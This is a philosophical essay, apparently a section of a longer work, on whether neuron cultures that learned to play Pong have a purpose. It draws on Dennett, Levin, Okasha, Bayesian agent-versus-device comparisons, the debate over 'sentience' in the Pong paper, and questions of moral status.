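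One objection is that the usefulness of the intentional stance depends on who is predicting. A being that could calculate the motion of every atom would never need it, so people might seem to have purposes only to predictors who can't do that calculation. Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can. A man phones his wife to say that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martians could make the same prediction by tracking particles, but they would have no idea how the human made it so easily, because they would be missing a real pattern in the couple's behaviour.

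In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett tied this to compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item, even if that description contains a few errors. On his view, an attribution of purpose can be true, rather than just a useful fiction, and the pattern in behaviour makes it true.

### Goals of every size

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, extends the intentional stance to cells and tissues. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes what happened when researchers put tadpoles' eyes, jaws and other organs in abnormal positions. The organs moved along unusual routes and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. Levin attributes the goal of forming a face to the group of cells, because a single cell couldn't have the layout of a face as its target.

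In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) treat goals as a matter of degree. On their view, a system needs only persistence and plasticity to have a goal, so a thermostat has a rudimentary one and a lump of granite has none. They list 24 further abilities, such as learning, planning and choosing one's own goals, that roughly determine how intelligent an agent is. They deny that this makes all matter intelligent.

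Levin and Resnik want experiments to decide where a system belongs on the scale. One sign is what it takes to change its behaviour. Someone has to adjust a clock's parts, while training works on a dog and an argument may persuade a person. By this standard the Pong cultures rank above the clock, since feedback changed how they played without anyone rewiring them. But the standard is easy to meet, because the tray of marbles that someone shakes until the pattern is right would meet it too.

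Levin also measures agents by the size of their goals. He calls this a cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that a flash of light can reach. The cone contains all the events that a system can measure, model and try to affect, and it is as large as the largest goal the system can pursue. A bacterium's cone might cover its immediate surroundings for a few seconds. A person can work for something that will happen on another continent after her death. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* presents the cone as a way to compare agents that have no natural relatives, including "hybrots", in which living neural tissue controls an artificial body.

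A Pong culture's cone would be small. On the published evidence, it extends from recent pulses to the consequences of a hit or miss a few seconds later. The cultures did not retain their improvement between sessions, which gives no reason to extend the cone beyond twenty minutes. Its width is harder to state because, although the simulated court has a width, the cells received only pulses at eight contacts.

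A large cone also doesn't imply much ability. A thermostat that heats a stadium regulates a bigger space than a mouse does, and a program that schedules thirty years of mortgage payments has a longer time horizon than a dog. Levin can reply that the cone measures only scale, and that the longer list covers abilities. That is reasonable, but then the size of a system's largest goal is weak evidence of whether the system has a purpose in any demanding sense.

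Levin and Dennett defended this way of speaking in "Cognition all the way down", a 2020 essay in *Aeon*. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The beginnings of purpose*, they argued that even a single cell is an agent with its own agenda, and that biologists should stop insisting that such language is only a metaphor. They didn't claim that cells are conscious. Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" to describe how a system can have a goal without understanding that it has one.

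Bourrat and Barron find Dennett's involvement surprising, because parts of the essay read as if goals were real features of living things and not just a useful way to describe them. His involvement is less surprising if he thought useful descriptions can pick out real patterns. But Bourrat and Barron are right that talk of purposes can mislead. Biologists once thought the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her young, which obscured how the workers collectively control her.

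### Does the system have one purpose?

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when biologists are justified in treating an organism as an agent. He is much more sceptical of treating natural selection as an agent that "chooses" which traits to favour. His main condition for organisms is unity of purpose, which means that an organism's evolved traits must work together towards a single overall goal. For most organisms, that goal is to survive and reproduce. A hawk's eyes, wings and claws all help it catch prey, so it makes sense to ask what the hawk is trying to do.

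The parts of an organism do not always work together. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so gets into about 90% of their offspring instead of half. Many mice that inherit two copies die before birth or are sterile. Part of the genome promotes its own spread at the expense of the rest, so an observer who treats the mouse as an agent with one goal will make bad predictions.

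Natural selection has never acted on neuronal cultures, so reproductive success can't give a culture a single goal. Learning might provide something similar if a culture acquired several different responses that all served the same outcome. The cultures that played Pong had only one kind of response, so there was hardly any question of whether different responses shared a goal.

Bourrat and Barron propose a rougher test, which is whether a thing can keep itself going and, where applicable, reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms can, and so can a honey bee colony. Genes, organs and most tissues can't, because they depend on a particular position in something larger. A thing that fails isn't a candidate for having goals, though it can still be useful to say what it is for, as people do with the heart.

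Bourrat and Barron apply the test to organoids, taking the laboratory as the environment. Organoids fail because they would die almost anywhere in the room except in the equipment that sustains them. A Pong culture would fail for the same reason. But a hospital patient on a ventilator would also die if moved to a random spot in the building, and she has goals. They admit that the choice of environment is somewhat arbitrary, and a culture might do much better if the environment were the inside of the incubator. The test is therefore a better guide to whether something normally functions as a part than to whether it has a purpose.

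### Agents and devices

In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. A device description says directly which output follows each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts whatever would achieve it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then compares them:

odds of agent to device, after the behaviour = odds beforehand × P(behaviour, if agent) ÷ P(behaviour, if device).

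Suppose a culture makes ten paddle movements, eight of them towards the ball. If we describe it as an agent that tries to reach the ball and succeeds 80% of the time, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If we describe it as a device that moves the paddle at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0010. If the two descriptions were equally probable beforehand, the agent description is now about seven times as probable as the random one.

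But a random device is a weak alternative to compare with the agent description. Another device could follow the rule "when the pulse means 'ball above', move up 80% of the time, and when it means 'ball below', move down 80% of the time". This rule gives exactly the same predictions as the agent description, so the odds between the two stay even however long the culture plays.

If shorter descriptions start with better odds, length could break the tie. For an animal that finds its way to food from anywhere in a maze of 36 squares, a list of the right move in each square takes 72 bits (two for each choice among four directions). Naming the square with the food takes only about 5 bits, plus the bits needed to explain how the animal finds a route. The simplified version of Pong has only two situations and two moves, so the complete list takes 2 bits. Naming a goal can't shorten that by much,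 so Pong is too easy a game for the intentional stance to show a clear gain.

Changing the outcome's value could also break the tie between the two descriptions. Suppose that after devaluation an agent should respond at random, while the device should still respond correctly 80% of the time, and that five of the next ten responses are correct. This sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰ under the agent description, about nine times its probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ under the device description. Adding a rule about devalued outcomes could make the device description fit, but each added rule makes it longer. The devaluation test is therefore as useful to followers of Dennett as to people who want to know what is happening inside the system.

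### Four choices behind every verdict

The result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, which they divide into four conditions, and claim that each depends on a choice:

- *A boundary.* An agent has to be distinct from its surroundings, but there are often several reasonable places to draw the line. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as something the person uses.
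- *A source of action.* A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks a wall over. In less obvious cases, whether an action comes from the system can depend on which variables someone includes in a causal model of it.
- *A goal.* One could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a principle for deciding which ones are meaningful, and Dennett's criterion is one such principle.
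- *Adaptation.* A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule itself.

They call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They acknowledge that they haven't defined a frame exactly or given a formal proof.

Their examples show that people have to make these choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. One argument uses a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a goal from behaviour. The result is that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. But a system that gets zero whatever it does might do anything, so this "goal" predicts behaviour no better than guessing, and it would score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. Its failure to predict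 is a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on the observer's taste.

A claim can also be true even if it depends on a frame of reference. A seated train passenger is motionless relative to the carriage and moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, and they conflict only if the frame is omitted. Attributions of agency can likewise be true relative to a frame.

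### Where does the Pong player end?

In the Pong experiment, the boundary makes the biggest difference:

| What is inside the boundary | What crosses it | Most plausible goal |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Nutrients, waste and signals | Staying alive |
| The culture | Pulses in, firing out | Predictable pulses, if it has a goal |
| The culture, chip and interface | The ball's position in, paddle movements out | Hitting the ball |
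| All of these and the game | Very little during play | Long rallies, but with no outside world to act on |
| All of these and the researchers | Supplies in, published results out | Finding out whether neurons can learn Pong |

The third row is the most interesting because moving the boundary turns the "externally defined" goal into an internal one, although nothing in the laboratory changes. The rule that a miss brings random pulses is in the software. If the boundary encloses only the culture, that rule belongs to the environment, and other people have imposed a standard on the cells. If it also encloses the interface, the system contains its own standard for a good shot and reacts when it falls short.

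These attributions don't contradict each other. People go wrong when they combine the goal from one row with the owner from another, as in "the neurons were trying to hit the ball". Bourrat and Barron call this a form of the metonymic fallacy, in which people credit a part with something that belongs only to the whole.

Some boundaries also suit a given question better than others. A researcher who wants to know whether cells can learn should draw the boundary around the culture and leave the software out.

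### Looking for the goal inside

A realist about purpose holds that an attribution of purpose is true because of something inside the system that specifies the end and guides behaviour towards it, and that successful prediction is only evidence for the attribution.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to require more than the right behaviour. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible hour-long conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table its programmers filled in beforehand. We could predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance, but the machine doesn't seem to understand anything. A similar table could list what someone saving for a house would do in every situation, and a robot that followed it wouldn't seem to want a house.

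A defender of Dennett can answer that no such table could exist, since it would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Anything that could behave so flexibly would need a more compact internal organisation, and representing the goal is an obvious way to get one. This is a good answer in practice, because it makes flexible behaviour strong evidence of inner structure. But a defender who gives it also concedes that people are looking for structure when they ask whether a system has a purpose.

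Sometimes researchers can find that structure. Levin and Resnik describe tissue in planarian flatworms as storing an electrical memory of what to build after an injury. Levin's group briefly disrupted the signals between cells in worm fragments, which caused the fragments to regrow with a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again weeks later, without further treatment, the pieces again grew two heads, although their genes were unchanged.

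Damage can also change where a process ends up, as when a jammed valve makes a tank overflow. The flatworms are a better case for the realist because the altered worms still repaired themselves, but towards a different body. That is what one would expect if the treatment had changed a setting but left the machinery that acts on it intact. Similarly, when Bush and colleagues rewrote the Sokoban network's plan, the network took a different route but still solved the puzzle.

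Levin and Resnik also call the detection of agency "observer-dependent (not objective)". This can be reconciled with their realism if only the detection depends on the observer. Someone without the right instruments wouldn't notice the flatworm's electrical pattern, but the pattern would still determine how many heads grew.

A realist has to say that nobody knows whether a Pong culture has a purpose. Researchers haven't found a pattern of activity that specifies either predictable input or hitting the ball as its goal, and that they could alter to make the culture pursue something else. Finding one would be better evidence of a goal than any increase in rally length.

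### The argument over "sentience"

Most of the published dispute about the Pong paper was about the word "sentient" rather than "purpose". In March 2023 the journal *Neuron* printed the letter by Balci and colleagues and the researchers' reply. The letter's thirty signatories objected mainly to the claim that the cells had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. They contrasted the favourable press coverage with what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists, which they argued was legitimate. The reply makes clear that they also accused the team of overselling the work, using terms without support and leaving out earlier research.

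Kagan and colleagues acknowledged that their introduction had omitted studies the critics identified, and agreed that misunderstandings shouldn't drive debates about ethics. But they rejected the charge of seeking publicity, saying that they had briefed experienced science reporters and made no claims about cures. They also pointed out that their preprint had been public since 2021, and that comments on it had led them to add a clear definition of "sentience" to the final paper.

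Anyone who read the paper could see that it used "sentience" to mean responsiveness, so the definition is a real defence against the charge that the researchers claimed the cells could feel. Their other arguments are weaker. The count of 71 definitions was for "intelligence" rather than "sentience", and it shows that the word's meaning is unsettled, not that any particular use of it is clear. They also reported that under 9% of the response to their work was negative, but that measures how people felt about the news, and readers who wrongly thought the cells could feel might have been delighted.

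Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, quote a passage from the Pong paper that sets a higher standard than the definition. A sentient system must learn how its actions affect the world and infer when to adopt a behaviour, and "it must be able to predict how its actions will influence the environment". None of the experiments showed that the cells made such predictions. So even in the technical sense of "sentient", which doesn't imply feeling, the evidence supports the definition much better than this higher standard.

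Kagan and colleagues are more careful in the paper's summary than in its title. They write only that the neurons adjusted their firing in a way that "suggests the ability to learn to perform goal-oriented tasks". There would have been much less to object to if the title had made that claim. Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the result without using the title's vocabulary. In comments to the Science Media Centre, she called it "super cool" and described what the cells did as simple circuit responses.

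Rouleau and Levin (2023) defend Kagan and colleagues in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, citing the critics' letter as an example of gatekeeping. They complain that biologists call a change "learning" in an animal but mere "adaptation" in a slime mould, even when they can't tell the two apart by measurement. This is a fair complaint about learning. But Rouleau and Levin define sentience as the capacity for subjective experience, which they say nobody can measure directly, and Kagan and colleagues said they didn't intend that meaning.

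Balci and colleagues were right that "sentience" was a bad word for the title, even though Kagan and colleagues had defined it. Neither letter settled whether the cells had a purpose. A culture could respond adaptively to input, and so be sentient in the weak technical sense that Kagan and colleagues defined, without acting to achieve a goal.

### Agreeing on words

Kagan and colleagues' reply called for glossaries and, in the longer term, a shared vocabulary. A year later, in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (2024), Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues decided that glossaries would burden readers too much and invited other researchers to help write standard definitions. Levin was one of the paper's seventeen authors.

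They proposed a modified Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Language models would draft the first definitions from existing literature. If the experts still disagreed about a term, a weighted vote would decide.

Authors would also say whether they were using a word empirically or in a "nominally qualitative" way. An empirical use refers to something measurable, such as learning, while a nominally qualitative use refers to a subjective perspective, as "phenomenal consciousness" usually does. Making this distinction would have prevented some of the confusion about "sentience", but it would help less with "purpose". Researchers can measure whether a response survives devaluation, but they can't measure whether passing that test is enough for having a purpose. A vote could settle what the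 word means in journals without answering that question.

No agreed list seems to have appeared, and usage still varies. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (2024) describes definitions of sentience that range from any response to a stimulus, which would make plants sentient, to having a life that matters to oneself. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) uses the word for a kind of regulation in single cells that needn't involve experience. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (2026) treats sentience as a form of consciousness.

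### Would a purpose give a culture moral status?

Something has moral status if people should take its interests into account for its own sake. Whether having a purpose would give cultured neurons moral status depends on what moral status requires.

Many philosophers think moral status requires feeling, and in particular experiences that are good or bad for whoever has them. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* notes that a being that saw colours but didn't mind anything it saw would be a disputed case. On this view, proving that a culture acted for an outcome wouldn't be enough to show that it had moral status.

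Milford and colleagues also think conscious experience is what matters, and they argue from the Pong researchers' own theory, the free energy principle. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who has worked with Friston, links unpleasant feelings to rising free energy. If he is right, a system that learns from bursts of unpredictable input is the kind to worry about. Milford and colleagues conclude that the Pong culture may well not be conscious but that refined versions could be, and they recommend caution. Their argument is speculative, because the free energy principle also describes many systems that few people think can feel.

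It would also be hard to check. One test for consciousness in patients disturbs the brain with a magnetic pulse and measures how complex the response is. Milford and colleagues expect that a Pong culture has too few neurons to score highly, and point out that no one would know how to interpret its score. Regulators face the same uncertainty about larger tissues. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) lists whether organoids could become sentient among the field's open ethical questions.

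Other views tie moral status to agency but differ in how much they require. Immanuel Kant required the ability to act on principles that one can reason about, and no neuron culture comes close to that. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, considers whether a less demanding kind of agency, involving states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions, could be enough for moral status without consciousness. A culture that passed the devaluation test would have something a little like a belief and a desire, but it would still be far from an agent that plans or reflects on its aims.

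The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor required even less, arguing in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living organism, conscious or not, deserves moral consideration because its activities aim at its own good. He excluded machines on the grounds that their purposes come from the people who made them. A neuron culture fits neither category well. Its cells are alive and maintain themselves, but the culture isn't an organism, and people chose the game it plays.

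Views based on agency also face the problem of where to draw the agent's boundary. If the culture's goal is predictable input, every miss frustrates that goal, and a steady signal would serve it better than the game. If the goal is to hit the ball, and it belongs to the culture and interface together, switching off the software would destroy the agent while leaving every cell alive.
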